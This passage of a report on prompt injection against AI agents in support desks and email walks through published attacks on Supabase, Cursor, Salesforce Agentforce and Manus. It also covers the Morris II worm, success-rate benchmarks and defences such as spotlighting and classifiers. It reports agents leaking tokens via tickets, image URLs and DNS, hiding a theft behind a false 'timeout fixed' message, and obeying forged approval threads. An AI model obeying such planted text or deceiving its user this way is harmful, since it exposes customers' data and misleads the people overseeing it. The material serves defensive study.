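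A second demonstration came from the security company General Analysis, and concerned Supabase, which provides databases to software developers. Supabase's databases support row-level security, a set of rules that determine which records each account can read or change. Pomerium, a vendor of access controls, describes three roles in the demonstration:

| Role | Access |
|---|---|
| Customer using the public support form | Can create only their own ticket and messages |
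| Support employee | Can read and answer tickets, but can't read sensitive tables |
| Developer's agent | Can run any query on any table |

The developer used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, connected to the database through Supabase's MCP server. Willison (2025) describes the attack in *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database*. The attacker submitted a ticket asking the agent to read a private table of integration tokens, which are keys to other services, and add its contents to the ticket as a new message. When the developer later asked Cursor to list the latest support tickets, the agent read the attacker's instructions, queried the table and added the tokens to the ticket, where the attacker could see them.

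The attack worked because a developer with far more access than the support staff used an assistant to read the support queue. An assistant with only a support employee's permissions couldn't have leaked that table. A company that restricts its support staff's assistant may therefore still be at risk from anyone else who uses an assistant to read tickets.

Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025) rejects the claim that the company's MCP server bypasses row-level security, but acknowledges that the server ran with higher privileges in this case. Both sides are describing the same set-up. As with Hardy's compiler, no access check failed, because the database correctly applied its rules, which exempt the role the agent was using.

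Willison doesn't say whether the developer approved the calls. Supabase says most programs of this kind, including Cursor, ask the user to approve each call. The company recommends leaving approval on, but warns that users tire of approving calls and that part of a call may be off the screen.

Supabase had already tried wrapping query results in warnings to the model and using classifiers to find dangerous text, but these measures reduced the risk without removing it. Its main advice now is never to connect an agent to production data, meaning a business's live records. Developers can follow this by working on a copy with invented customers, but a support desk can't, because its agent has to handle real customers' tickets.

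A read-only connection would have stopped this theft, as Willison points out, because the agent couldn't have written the tokens into the ticket. But the agent could still have read the table, and if it could open web addresses, it could have sent the tokens out that way.

### From a support email to a developer's editor

Text from a support ticket may reach a developer's AI tool even if the developer never looks at the support queue. Many companies automatically copy tickets from Zendesk into Jira, where developers keep their tasks. Zenity Labs described how an email to a support address could become a Zendesk ticket, then a Jira ticket, and then part of the prompt in a developer's copy of Cursor. Marina Simakov of Zenity published the findings on August 1, 2025, according to Snyk Labs' *What is the “Cursor + Jira MCP 0-Click” vulnerability?* (2025).

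Cursor is a valuable target because it runs on the developer's computer. It can read the code repository, which often contains keys and passwords that shouldn't be there, and some developers also give it access to other files. In the first test, the developer asked Cursor for help with a Jira ticket that contained a request for secret keys. Cursor refused and cited good security practice. After Simakov revised the ticket, Cursor found an access token in the repository and sent it out.

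She describes two ways the token could leak. Cursor could request a web address containing the token, or post the token as a comment on the Jira ticket. If the company copies Jira comments back to Zendesk, the attacker might receive the token as a reply from customer support.

The planted text also included an instruction for Cursor to tell the developer only that there had been a timeout and that it was now fixed. A developer who believed this would close the ticket.

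For the second test, Simakov put dummy credentials for Amazon's cloud service on the computer, outside the repository. Cursor's protection for external files was on, but it did not stop Cursor from reading them. Cursor rejected several versions of the ticket before one worked. Cursor then found the credentials and prepared to send them to an outside website.

It is less clear whether this second theft could have happened unattended. Both tests were meant to use auto-run, a mode in which Cursor calls tools without asking. Zenity says this mode is common because approving every call is exhausting. But Simakov first writes that auto-run was on in the second test, then later says she had turned it off as a precaution. If the later statement is right, Cursor found the credentials but didn't send them. Both tests also started with a ticket already in Jira, so Zenity described the path from the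 support email but didn't demonstrate it.

| Demonstration | Permissions the agent used | What the attacker obtained or could obtain | Approval of tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cato, Jira Service Management | The support engineer's | Internal data, written into the ticket | Not mentioned |
| General Analysis, Supabase | A database role exempt from row-level security | Integration tokens, written into the ticket | Not mentioned by Willison; Cursor asks unless the user turns this off |
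| Zenity, repository test | The developer's, on their own computer | An access token, by web request or Jira comment | None, with auto-run on |
| Zenity, cloud credentials test | The developer's, on their own computer | Dummy credentials, ready to send | Contradictory |

Zenity reported the problem on June 27, and Cursor's team replied three days later that it was a known issue. They said MCP servers connected to untrusted data are a serious risk, and advised users to review each server before installing it and to use only those that access trusted content. They also recommended listing a repository's sensitive files so that Cursor ignores them.

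Willison (2025), in *When a Jira Ticket Can Steal Your Secrets*, objects that this means keeping untrusted content away from the model, which is difficult because attackers have many ways to get it there. Zenity's case supports him. A developer who reviewed the Jira server would find a legitimate product from a well-known company, but some of its tickets were untrustworthy and came in through a connection to Zendesk that another department may have set up.

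Cursor's advice about sensitive files is more practical, since the agent can't leak a file it can't read. Zenity recommends it too, but only as a best effort. Cursor's team described the feature as protecting information stored in a repository, so it wouldn't have covered the cloud credentials.

Reviewing MCP servers also overlooks the editor's built-in tools. Here, Cursor's built-in tools read the local files and made the web request. Snyk Labs acknowledged that its free scanner wouldn't have detected this problem, because it examined only the servers that users had installed. Snyk has since extended the scanner to cover built-in tools. It looks for agents whose tools together form the lethal trifecta.

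### Two attacks through Salesforce's lead forms

Agents in sales departments also handle messages from strangers. Salesforce sells customer relationship management (CRM) software, which stores a company's records of customers, contacts and possible deals. Its Web-to-Lead feature provides a public form for new leads, and its Agentforce agents can read those leads and query other records.

The security company Noma reported an attack on Agentforce, called ForcedLeak, to Salesforce on July 28, 2025, according to The Hacker News (2025). An outsider submits a lead form containing planted text. When an employee later asks Agentforce about that lead, the agent collects data from other leads and adds it to the address of an image.

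Salesforce's content security policy (CSP) allowed images from a list of domains, including one that the company had once used but whose registration had expired. Noma's researchers registered that domain and received lead data in their server's logs, as Willison explains. The domains that Superhuman and Microsoft allowed had services that an attacker could misuse, but in Salesforce's case the attacker could buy the domain.

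Salesforce corrected the list, took back the expired domain, and introduced Trusted URLs, a control that stops agents from producing links to domains the company hasn't approved. These changes were in place by September 8, 2025, according to Hackread's *ForcedLeak Flaw in Salesforce Agentforce AI Agent Exposed CRM Data*. Salesforce also advised customers to check their existing leads for unusual submissions. Text planted before the repair would still be in the database.

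These changes affected where the data could go. A stranger could still put text in the form, the agent could still treat that text as an instruction, and it could still query records unrelated to the lead.

On September 24, 2026, Zenity published SalesBleed, another attack that starts with a Web-to-Lead form. Poireault (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk*, reports that the planted text took effect when an agent processed the lead during normal work. The agent retrieved company names and deal sizes and sent them out through DNS lookups, which bypassed Trusted URLs and didn't require anyone to click anything.

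DNS can carry data because a program has to look up a server's name before contacting it. That lookup normally ends at a name server chosen by the domain's owner, who can record the name. If an attacker owns the domain and the name contains a customer's details, the attacker receives those details even if no page loads.

Zenity reported the flaw in June 2026, and Salesforce finished fixing the bypass on August 18. According to Zenity, an attacker could have used the planted text to request anything the agent's query tool could reach, which in a typical installation includes accounts and contacts. *Salesforce Agentforceの「SalesBleed」脆弱性* (三村, 2026) adds that an attacker could also make Agentforce post phishing messages in Slack. Employees would receive these messages from their own company's agent, in a channel they use for work.

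In August 2025, Zenity described an attack on Salesforce's Einstein assistant through Web-to-Case and Email-to-Case, which turn form entries and emails into support cases. In April 2026, Capsule Security reported that public forms could make Agentforce leak data, according to the OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks* (2026). With the two attacks above, that makes four published attacks on Salesforce's AI products in just over a year, all starting with text from outside the company.

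Each repair was still worthwhile because it ended a working attack. But an attacker needs only one open route for sending data out, so Salesforce has to close them all. The description of the SalesBleed repair mentions only the bypass of Trusted URLs, so the agent may be as likely as before to follow instructions in a lead.

### An email that ran code

Some agents can write and run programs as well as use business tools. One is Manus, a general-purpose agent that users can connect to Gmail. TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email* describes how Salt Labs, a group of security researchers, tested it in 2026.

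Salt first sent an ordinary planted instruction, and Manus flagged it to the user as malicious. But the researchers concluded that Manus had already begun to follow the instruction when a safety mechanism stopped it. If they were right, the user's safety depended on that mechanism detecting every dangerous action in time.

The researchers then disguised a short piece of program code in an email. Manus ran the code on a server, apparently while trying to decode the message, and warned the user only afterwards.

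The code was a harmless test statement and ran in the agent's own environment, not on the user's computer. TechRadar doesn't report that Salt took any data. The damage malicious code could do would depend on what that environment could reach, such as the user's files or connected accounts. Salt reported the flaw through Meta's bug bounty programme and says the attack no longer works.

The case also suggests a problem with requiring an agent to get approval only before it sends a message or changes a record. Decoding an email looks like part of reading it, so an agent under that rule might well have run the code without asking.

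### Messages that spread themselves

An agent that answers email can pass a planted instruction on to other agents. Cohen, Bitton and Nassi (2024) studied this in *Here Comes The AI Worm*, using a worm they named Morris II after one that spread across the early internet in 1988.

The worm is a piece of text that makes the model copy the text into its answer, makes the model do something harmful, and gets the answer sent to another person whose assistant will read it. Because of the copying, the agent's output contains the whole attack again, whereas an attack that uses other planted instructions ends when the agent has done what the attacker wanted.

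In one experiment, researchers used an email assistant that stores incoming mail and searches it when drafting replies. The assistant receives and stores an email containing a worm. When someone else writes to the user, the search retrieves the stored email, and the model writes a reply that includes both the worm and private information from the user's mail. The recipient's assistant stores that reply, and the process can start again.

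In another test, the text was hidden in an image, and the assistant used a model to decide what to do with each message. The image made the assistant forward the email to other people, which would be useful to a spammer. The researchers tested their methods on Gemini Pro, GPT-4 and LLaVA, a model that can read images. They built the email assistants themselves, and all three models are now several generations old, so the results are weak evidence of how well the worm would work on a current product.

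The first experiment is more worrying for a support desk. The email worm that Greshake and colleagues tested had to look up contacts, but Morris II needs only an assistant that sends its drafts automatically, because the people who write in supply the addresses. A company might consider automatic replies a modest feature and never call the resulting system an agent.

Whether a worm spreads depends on how many other assistants each infected assistant infects. If an infected assistant sends the worm's text to n people, and a share p of them have an assistant that reads the text and passes it on, it causes n × p new infections on average. With 50 recipients and a share of 1%, the average is 0.5 and the worm soon dies out. With a share of 4%, the average is 2, and ten rounds of doubling from one infected assistant would lead to more than 1,000 new infections.

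Most people who write to an invoicing company probably don't have an assistant that answers their mail unsupervised, so p may be very small today. It would rise if more customers and suppliers used one. Two companies with automatic assistants could also pass the worm back and forth. A helpdesk that ignores messages marked as automatic, as GitLab's does, would stop it if the other company's replies carried that mark.

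### Demonstrations and confirmed harm

Security companies produced nearly all of these attacks, and several sell protection against them. Cato's report, for example, recommends blocking some tool calls with Cato's own product. The findings can still be correct, and Salesforce's repairs confirm that at least the flaws in its product were real. But the researchers chose the set-ups and could revise the planted text until it worked. None of them reports a success rate for these attacks on tickets and lead forms.

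None of the companies involved has confirmed that an attacker used one of these methods to steal a customer's data. Supabase says it knows of no report of a customer losing data through MCP. The OECD's entry on Capsule's findings is weak evidence of harm. It states that attackers exploited the flaws, but it is machine-written and otherwise describes only a discovery by researchers.

According to Hackread's *Agentjacking*, the security company Tenet ran a controlled test outside the laboratory, using planted error reports to make coding agents at more than 100 organisations run its test code. The count is Tenet's own, but it suggests that real companies have agents that will act on an outsider's text.

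Attackers have already used tickets to break into an organisation with no AI involved. In April 2010, someone posted a disguised link in the Jira system of the Apache Software Foundation, which oversees many open-source projects. According to Willison's summary of the foundation's report, several administrators clicked it, and the linked page stole their login sessions. The attackers then altered Jira to record passwords and sent password reset emails to the team. One of the new passwords also opened an account with full control of a server.

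## How often the attacks succeed and what has been seen in use

Demonstrations on real products show that these attacks are possible but give little idea of how often they succeed. Controlled tests measure the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the model follows the planted instruction. Published rates for email assistants range from under 1% to over 95%, largely because the tests differ in how hard the attacker tried and what counted as an attempt.

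### Microsoft's email challenge

*LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes a public contest, run by Microsoft researchers and academic colleagues, in which 839 people attacked a simulated email assistant. Each participant wrote an email, and a simulated user then gave the assistant a fixed request. To win, the participant had to make the assistant send a particular message, which the user hadn't asked for, to a particular address.

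| Level | The user's request | The attacker's task |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Summarise the two latest emails | Get a set message sent |
| 2 | Summarise the ten latest emails | Get a set message sent |
| 3 | Answer a question about a project, using ten emails found by a search | Get the email retrieved, then the message sent |
| 4 | Answer a question about a budget, using ten emails found by a search | Get the email retrieved, then a profit forecast from another email sent |

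Participants couldn't see the assistant's answers, but they knew which defence they were facing. After each attempt, the organisers told them which steps had worked. Failed attempts carried no penalty. The assistant ran on Phi-3-medium or GPT-4o-mini, two small models from 2024.

The first phase ran from December 9, 2024 to February 3, 2025 and drew 370,724 submissions. About 362,000 of these emails reached the model's prompt, and 180,000 of those went undetected. The assistant called the sending tool for 7,200 of the undetected emails, and in 3,000 cases, or 0.8% of all submissions, it sent the right message to the right address. Another 21,400 emails produced the right tool call, but a detector had flagged them. Adding these would raise the rate to about 6.6%, though people who didn't have to evade a detector would have written different emails.

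Both percentages include every failed experiment, so they depend as much on how people played as on how safe the assistant was. The researchers therefore also counted the share of teams that eventually solved each challenge. On level 4, with GPT-4o-mini behind all the defences at once, 16.6% of the teams that tried succeeded. This figure is more useful for a support desk, because a determined attacker keeps trying, as a team does.

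A second phase in March and April 2025 used stronger defences, and nobody beat GPT-4o-mini when all the defences were in place. But this phase included only the first two levels, and the organisers had changed so many things at once that they couldn't tell which change had helped.

They later replayed attacks from the contest on models that hadn't been part of it, without adapting the text. GPT-4o made the unauthorised call in 58% of cases, GPT-5 mini in 47% and GPT-5, with its reasoning set to high, in 22.8%. SecAlign, which Meta trained specifically to resist prompt injection, made the call in 32%. These rates aren't comparable with the contest's 0.8%, because emails in the replay didn't also have to evade a detector.

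Newer models resisted attacks better. GPT-5.4 wrote 500 new attacks based on the techniques that had worked in the contest, and 18% of them succeeded against GPT-5.4-mini and 2% against GPT-5.2. Nobody revised the failed attacks, so a persistent attacker could probably have raised both success rates.

Results also depend on what else the assistant has been told to do. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* reports that SecAlign sent nothing when it was given 4,300 emails from the same contest and told to summarise them and flag anything suspicious.

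### AgentDojo and the NIST test

Most benchmarks reuse a fixed set of attacks, typically 100 to 1,000 built from templates, according to Abdelnabi and colleagues. AgentDojo, a widely used example that researchers at ETH Zurich released in 2024, simulates an office workspace, a travel service, a Slack workspace and a bank. In each, the agent has a legitimate task from its user and reads data containing instructions for a malicious one. The attack succeeds if the agent completes the malicious task.

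The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, tested how far a low attack success rate on AgentDojo can be trusted. CAISI described the test in *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, released on January 17, 2025. It used an October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of the models most resistant to AgentDojo's attacks. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time.

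CAISI staff and testers from the UK AI Security Institute then wrote new attacks for this model. They developed the attacks on some of the office tasks and measured them on other tasks they had set aside. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in the travel, Slack and banking settings, which they had not been written for.

Both measurements used the same model, so the 11% mainly reflected its resistance to known attacks. The 81% is now out of date because the model is two years old, but the same gap appears with later models. Attacks on GPT-5 succeeded at most 0.2% of the time on earlier benchmarks for agents, compared with 22.8% for the emails from Microsoft's contest.

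CAISI also measured success rates for individual malicious tasks. Five of them, ranging from sending a harmless email to a stranger to stealing files and demanding a ransom for them, had an average success rate of 57%. The agent often downloaded and ran a malicious script but rarely completed a large theft of data. The average can therefore overstate or understate the risk to a particular company. The relevant figure is the success rate for the worst thing that company's own agent is able to do.

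### Emails that claim the user has approved

The attacks in AgentDojo are commands placed where they don't belong. The May 2026 paper *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* instead tested ordinary-looking business emails whose senders claim authority they don't have. The user asked the assistant only for a summary, but the assistant could also send email. Its standing instructions allowed this when the user had authorised it or a verifiable company policy supported it.

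A first set of emails got Claude Sonnet 4.6 to send an unauthorised reply in one of 150 scenarios (0.67%). The researchers then had another copy of the same model write the attacks. This copy could read the assistant's standing instructions and had up to 15 rounds in each of three separate runs, with feedback from a third model after every round. The success rate rose to 96.7%.

Persistence explains only part of that increase, since the attacking model's first email already succeeded in 61.4% of cases. A change of approach mattered more, and the most common method was to include a forged earlier message in which the user appeared to give permission. Sonnet called the claim of authority in one of the original emails a prompt injection, but when it read the forged version, it described the permission as something the user had explicitly stated. The sender supplies everything in the body of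 an email, including the quoted messages, and the model had no record of where those messages came from to check them against.

The researchers then tried the best emails, unchanged, on other models. The success rate ranged from 63.3% on GPT-5.4 to 92.6% on Gemini 3 Pro, with 89.3% on GPT-5.2. An attacker could therefore develop an email on one model and use it against a company that runs another.

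The 96.7% figure doesn't measure the risk to a support desk. The test counted any email the assistant sent, even a note confirming receipt of a contract, and not just data theft. A stranger who writes to the invoicing company also doesn't normally have the assistant's standing instructions or a judge explaining why the last attempt failed.

A related experiment tested assistants without an attacker. In each of 100 scenarios, a colleague forwarded an outsider's email and asked for an internal action that the user had authorised, such as creating a ticket, and a reply to the outsider, which the user had not authorised. GPT-5.2 wrote to the outsider in 65% of cases, GPT-5.4 in 34% and Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. When the user had also specified that external messages required approval, the rates fell to 12% for GPT-5.2 and zero for the other two. One explicit sentence in an assistant's instructions may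 therefore prevent many mistakes of this kind, though the researchers didn't test that sentence against their forged emails.

### Whether agents will always fall for it

The claim in the paper's title rests on a general argument. Suppose a supplier's email says that the user has already agreed to renew a subscription, and the assistant can't check this. The assistant reads the same words whether the statement is true or forged, so it must confirm the renewal with the same probability, p, in both cases. If the statement is true, the assistant wrongly holds back with probability 1 − p, and if it is forged, the assistant wrongly acts with probability p, so the two error rates always add up to 1. An assistant that acts on only 5% of such forgeries will also refuse 95% of the genuine requests that look like them.

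This argument differs from David C's, which is that prompt injection may never go away because models can't separate instructions from data. A model that separated them perfectly would still have the supplier's problem, because "The user agreed to this" is information rather than an instruction, and an assistant that ignored all such information would be of little use for handling mail.

The proof is sound but narrower than the title suggests. The researchers acknowledge it doesn't show that two indistinguishable situations will always exist, because that depends on what the assistant can verify. An assistant at a support desk can verify a good deal. If a customer writes that a colleague has promised a refund, the promise should be in the ticket's history. If an email quotes an earlier message from the user, the original should be in the user's sent mail. The assistant can also ask the employee,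 which delays a genuine request without refusing it.

A human secretary who receives a forged approval faces the same choice, and companies have long handled it by telephoning the person who supposedly gave the approval. Some requests don't present this dilemma. The stranger with the failing export wants another customer's account details, and almost nothing he could truthfully write would justify sending them, so a fixed rule against it has little downside for the company.

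The argument therefore supports only the conclusion that an assistant acting alone on claims it can't check will sometimes be wrong, however good the model becomes. It doesn't establish a minimum rate of successful attacks.

### Rates for current models

AI companies now publish prompt injection results in system cards, which describe a new model's safety tests. Many of the figures come from Gray Swan, a company that develops such tests and runs public contests. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), who include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the US and British government institutes, analysed one of these contests. According to CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, more than 400 participants made over 250,000 attempts on 13 leading models, and at least one attempt succeeded against every model.

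The models differed sharply in how well they resisted attacks, and the more capable ones weren't consistently safer. Attacks that worked on the most resistant models tended to work on less resistant ones too, while the reverse was less likely. An attacker who doesn't know which model a company uses would therefore do best to practise on a resistant one.

Gray Swan has since turned attacks from its contests into a benchmark. Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 on July 24, and Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes the card's results. OpenAI published its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on September 3. Both system cards give the chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds.

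| Model | In Anthropic's card | In OpenAI's card |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | Not given |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% | Not given |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% | Not given |
| Muse Spark | 16.5% | Not given |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% | 27.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Not given | 8.5% |

GPT-5.6 Sol appears in both cards with different results, so the attacks, the test conditions or the version of Sol must have differed. The table therefore doesn't support the conclusion that Opus 5 is about four times as resistant as Astra. OpenAI used 1,810 attacks from two contests in 2026 and tested Astra with its safeguards switched on. Within each card, the newer model is clearly more resistant than its predecessor.

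Failure rates were lower in OpenAI's internal test, falling from 3.77% for Sol to 0.21% for Astra. The attacks came from GPT-Red, an automated attacker that OpenAI also used to train Astra. A model should do well against the kind of attack it was trained on, so Gray Swan's result is probably the better guide to how it handles unfamiliar ones. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* adds that such percentages are not the probability of a breach in a real product.

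The safety ranking of models can differ between the two kinds of test. In OpenAI's own tests, the other two GPT-5.6 models, Terra (3.32%) and Luna (2.94%), had slightly lower failure rates than Sol. On Gray Swan's benchmark in Anthropic's card, Sol was the most resistant of the three.

The success rate also depends on the program around the model. The technology news site VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, but when it operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. VentureBeat also reports that a single attempt against Opus 4.8 as a browser agent succeeded 31.5% of the time without safeguards and 0.5% with them. A company that builds its own assistant on a vendor's model may not get the safeguards that the vendor includes in its finished products.

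Opus 5 had no failures in 129 browser scenarios, a result The Decoder reported under the headline *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. It is a remarkable improvement, but 129 scenarios can't establish a rate of zero. Even if they were a random sample of everything an attacker might try, up to about 2.3% of scenarios could still be vulnerable at the usual 95% confidence level, and attackers don't choose scenarios at random.

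Agents sometimes disclose data even when nobody has planted an instruction, so a leak at a support desk isn't necessarily the result of an attack. OpenAI gave Astra deliberately tricky tasks in simulated workplace software, including email and sales programs, with ambiguous requests and complicated permissions. Astra disclosed data improperly in 4.3% of the relevant tests, and in 4.5% when it also had a policy telling it when to ask for approval. Sol, without that policy, did so in 14.1%.

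### Why a low rate may not protect an open address

An attacker can write to a public support address many times at almost no cost. Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of success and the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't affect or predict the result of another. Each attempt fails with probability 0.99, so all of 100 attempts fail with probability 0.99^100, or about 37%. The chance of at least one success is

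1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%

If n independent attempts each succeed with probability p, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^n. On Gray Swan's benchmark, single attempts against Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time. If that rate applied to a support desk and the attempts were independent, an attacker would need to send 347 emails for an even chance of at least one success.

Several published tests show how far real attempts are from being independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results for an older model after 1, 10 and 100 attempts. CAISI repeated each of its five malicious tasks 25 times. The last column below applies the formula to the success rate for one attempt.

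| Test | One attempt | Number of attempts | Measured | By the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5, Gray Swan | 0.2% | 15 | 2.0% | 3.0% |
| Opus 4.8, Gray Swan | 0.5% | 15 | 5.5% | 7.2% |
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan | 4.7% | 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan | 4.7% | 100 | 63% | 99% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, CAISI | 57% | 25 | 80% | Almost 100% |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface, no safeguards | 17.8% | 200 | 78.6% | Almost 100% |

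The formula overstates the risk in every row, and by more as the number of attempts grows, probably mainly because each published rate is an average over easy and hard cases. For example, if an assistant never obeys injected instructions in nine situations out of ten and obeys them 10% of the time in the tenth, its average rate is 1%. After 100 attempts in each situation, the attacker will almost certainly have succeeded in the vulnerable one, so the measured rate will be about 10%, while the formula gives 63%. This is only partly reassuring, because a company doesn't know in advance whether its own set-up is the vulnerable one.

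The outcomes of repeated attempts can also depend on one another in ways that help the company. If a model's temperature is zero, an email that fails once will usually fail again if it is resent. Staff might notice a hundred strange complaints about exports and block the sender.

Attackers succeed more often when each attempt teaches them something. In the May 2026 experiment, an extreme case, the success rate rose from 0.67% to 96.7% within 45 emails per scenario. In the first phase of Microsoft's contest, teams that eventually succeeded on a challenge made an average of 89 submissions before first getting past a text classifier, and 506 before first getting past a language model acting as judge. The number of submissions varied hugely, and the averages leave out the teams that gave up.

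How much a stranger can learn depends on what the company sends back. The invoicing company's assistant answers tickets by itself, so every reply shows him whether his last attempt worked. If the assistant only wrote summaries for employees, he would normally hear nothing about them and would have to keep guessing. He would also have to get his email into the prompt, which is the step Chang and colleagues studied.

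An attacker who doesn't care which company falls victim can send the same email to many of them. The expected number of successes is the number of attempts multiplied by the success rate, whether or not the attempts are independent. If 10,000 assistants read an email that works 0.2% of the time, it will succeed 20 times on average. Ordinary phishing makes money the same way, by sending enough emails to make up for a low response rate.

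### Planted text in real mail

There is much less evidence about what criminals actually send. Judging it requires separating three findings: that someone planted an instruction in a real email, that an assistant obeyed it, and that harm followed.

Barracuda's research, published on October 7, 2026, supports the first. According to Mascellino, the company analysed a phishing campaign whose sample email looked like ordinary internal correspondence. The email was sent from and addressed to the same mailbox, and its public-sector domain helped it pass filters based on sender reputation. It included a password-protected attachment and the password, and opening the attachment would lead to stolen credentials or malware. In case the recipient overlooked the email, it also contained hidden text that could make an assistant present it as legitimate or urgent.

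Mascellino doesn't report that any assistant did so, or that anyone lost money or data. Barracuda didn't give the size of the campaign. Even confirmed victims wouldn't prove that an assistant had played a part, because the attachment could also deceive people who had no assistant. An investigator would need to see the summary each victim had read.

Another of Barracuda's examples is a fake request for "maintenance mode" meant to make a support bot reveal its configuration. Mascellino calls the examples real-world cases but doesn't report where the request turned up or whether a bot complied.

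In the demonstrations on Gemini, Copilot and other products, the assistants did obey the emails, but researchers had written them. This evidence includes no case in which an assistant obeyed a criminal's email and a loss was confirmed.

One reason for the lack of confirmed harm may be that different companies hold the relevant records. An email security company such as Barracuda can search incoming messages for planted text, but it doesn't normally see what the recipient's assistant wrote afterwards. The assistant's provider can examine that output but may not know that an employee then paid a false invoice. The employer knows about the payment but may never suspect that the assistant's summary led to it. The lack of confirmed harm could therefore mean that these attacks are rare, that they mostly fail, or that nobody has connected the records.

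The companies publishing this evidence have opposing commercial interests. Barracuda sells email protection and benefits if customers think the threat is urgent. Anthropic and OpenAI sell models, publish their own attack rates, and benefit when those rates are low. Gray Swan sells security testing, and its contest paper has authors from companies whose models were being compared. These interests don't make the figures wrong, and Microsoft's researchers reported that their own company's classifier was the weakest detector in the contest. CAISI sells no product, but its test is the oldest of those that measured an attack rate for a leading model.

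Google and Microsoft are in the best position to supply the missing data, because each runs both the mailboxes and the assistants for many of its customers. They could count how many incoming emails contain planted instructions and how often those instructions change an assistant's answer.

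## Cleaning and screening messages before the model reads them

Helpdesk software can clean and check a stranger's text before an assistant reads it. At the invoicing company, the software could reduce the ticket about the failing export to the text that staff can see, delete invisible characters, mark the rest as untrusted and run a classifier on it. A model trained to give untrusted text less authority would then read it.

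### Reducing a message to what staff can see

joaxcar's rule is that an AI feature should summarise only what the user sees. To follow it, the software works out how the raw email will look on the page and passes only the visible words to the model. This removes HTML comments, white text on a white background and text too small to read.

Deleting HTML tags usually leaves hidden words behind, because they sit between the tags. To find them, the software has to calculate each passage's colour, size and position, as a browser does. It also has to interpret any markup that the product adds. The comment in rogerace's report to GitLab appeared to staff as a short greeting, while the AI review received much more text. A general HTML cleaner would probably have missed the extra text.

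Even a cleaner that removes all hidden content lets through anything visible, such as the forged email thread in Forcepoint's second test. It may also remove something useful, such as the address behind a link that a customer wants staff to check.

Cleaning also changes how well a classifier works. In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) removed the markup from harmless GitHub project descriptions, which cut the false alarm rate of a detector called PIGuard from 24.6% to 5.6%. But in a comparison in *BrowseSafe++* (2026), which tests detectors on web pages, the share of attacks caught was about 14 to 16 percentage points lower when the pages were in Markdown, even though the planted text was intact. A company should therefore test its classifier on cleaned tickets.

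### Removing invisible characters

Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, includes many that are invisible. Software can delete these from a ticket without changing how most messages look. This removes text written entirely in invisible characters and makes it harder to disguise a phrase by inserting them into it.

Deleting all zero-width characters would damage some legitimate mail, because Persian, several Indian languages and some emoji depend on them. It is safer to delete them only where the script or emoji doesn't need them.

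Look-alike letters are harder to handle than invisible characters because they are visible and may belong in the message. A Cyrillic "а" looks like a Latin "a", but a Russian customer needs the Cyrillic one. Software could convert look-alikes only in the copy it sends to the classifier and leave the original ticket unchanged. *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) includes both kinds of disguise in its tests of detectors. Neither removing invisible characters nor converting look-alikes affects an instruction written in ordinary letters.

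### Marking untrusted passages

The model still receives the cleaned ticket in the same stream as the developer's instructions. Hines, Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting*, proposed marking it so that the model can tell where it came from. They described three methods:

| Method | What the model receives |
|---|---|
| Delimiting | The ticket between a start mark and an end mark |
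| Datamarking | The ticket with a special character in place of every space |
| Encoding | The ticket converted to a scheme such as Base64 |

With each method, the developer's instructions explain the marking and tell the model not to obey anything in the marked text.

The researchers, who worked at Microsoft, tested this on 1,000 synthetic documents, each containing a planted instruction to reply with a single keyword. When GPT-3.5 Turbo summarised the documents with no defence in place, roughly 60% of the attacks succeeded. Delimiting cut that rate by about half, datamarking reduced it to 3.1%, and encoding reduced it to zero. Datamarking caused no measurable loss on four standard language tests, but GPT-3.5 Turbo made many more mistakes when reading encoded text, so the researchers recommend encoding only for highly capable models.

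An attacker who learns which mark a company uses can imitate it. For datamarking, Hines and colleagues suggest using a character from a Unicode range reserved for private use. The software can safely delete such characters from every incoming message before adding its own marks.

The original results came from 2023 models and one simple attack, and later tests were less favourable. In *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing*, Yu, Cheng and Liu (2026) found that delimiting lowered the success rate of AgentDojo's strongest attack only from 26.5% to 23.3% on OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b. In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) put marks throughout the retrieved text and saw little benefit on Gemini 2.0, even against attacks written without this defence in mind. A warning after the retrieved text, telling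 the model not to reveal private information, worked much better, but it would be awkward for a support assistant that has to send customers their own account details.

Delimiting takes little work, and GitLab uses it in several features, for example by putting tags around logs and code. According to GitLab's guardrails documentation, this helps reduce the risk, but no system can guarantee complete protection. Marking text this way also doesn't protect against false statements, such as a wrong invoice amount.

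### What a classifier catches

A classifier scores how likely a message is to contain an attack, and the software flags any message that scores above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also flags more harmless messages. Many classifiers are small models trained for this task, but a company can also use a general language model to judge messages.

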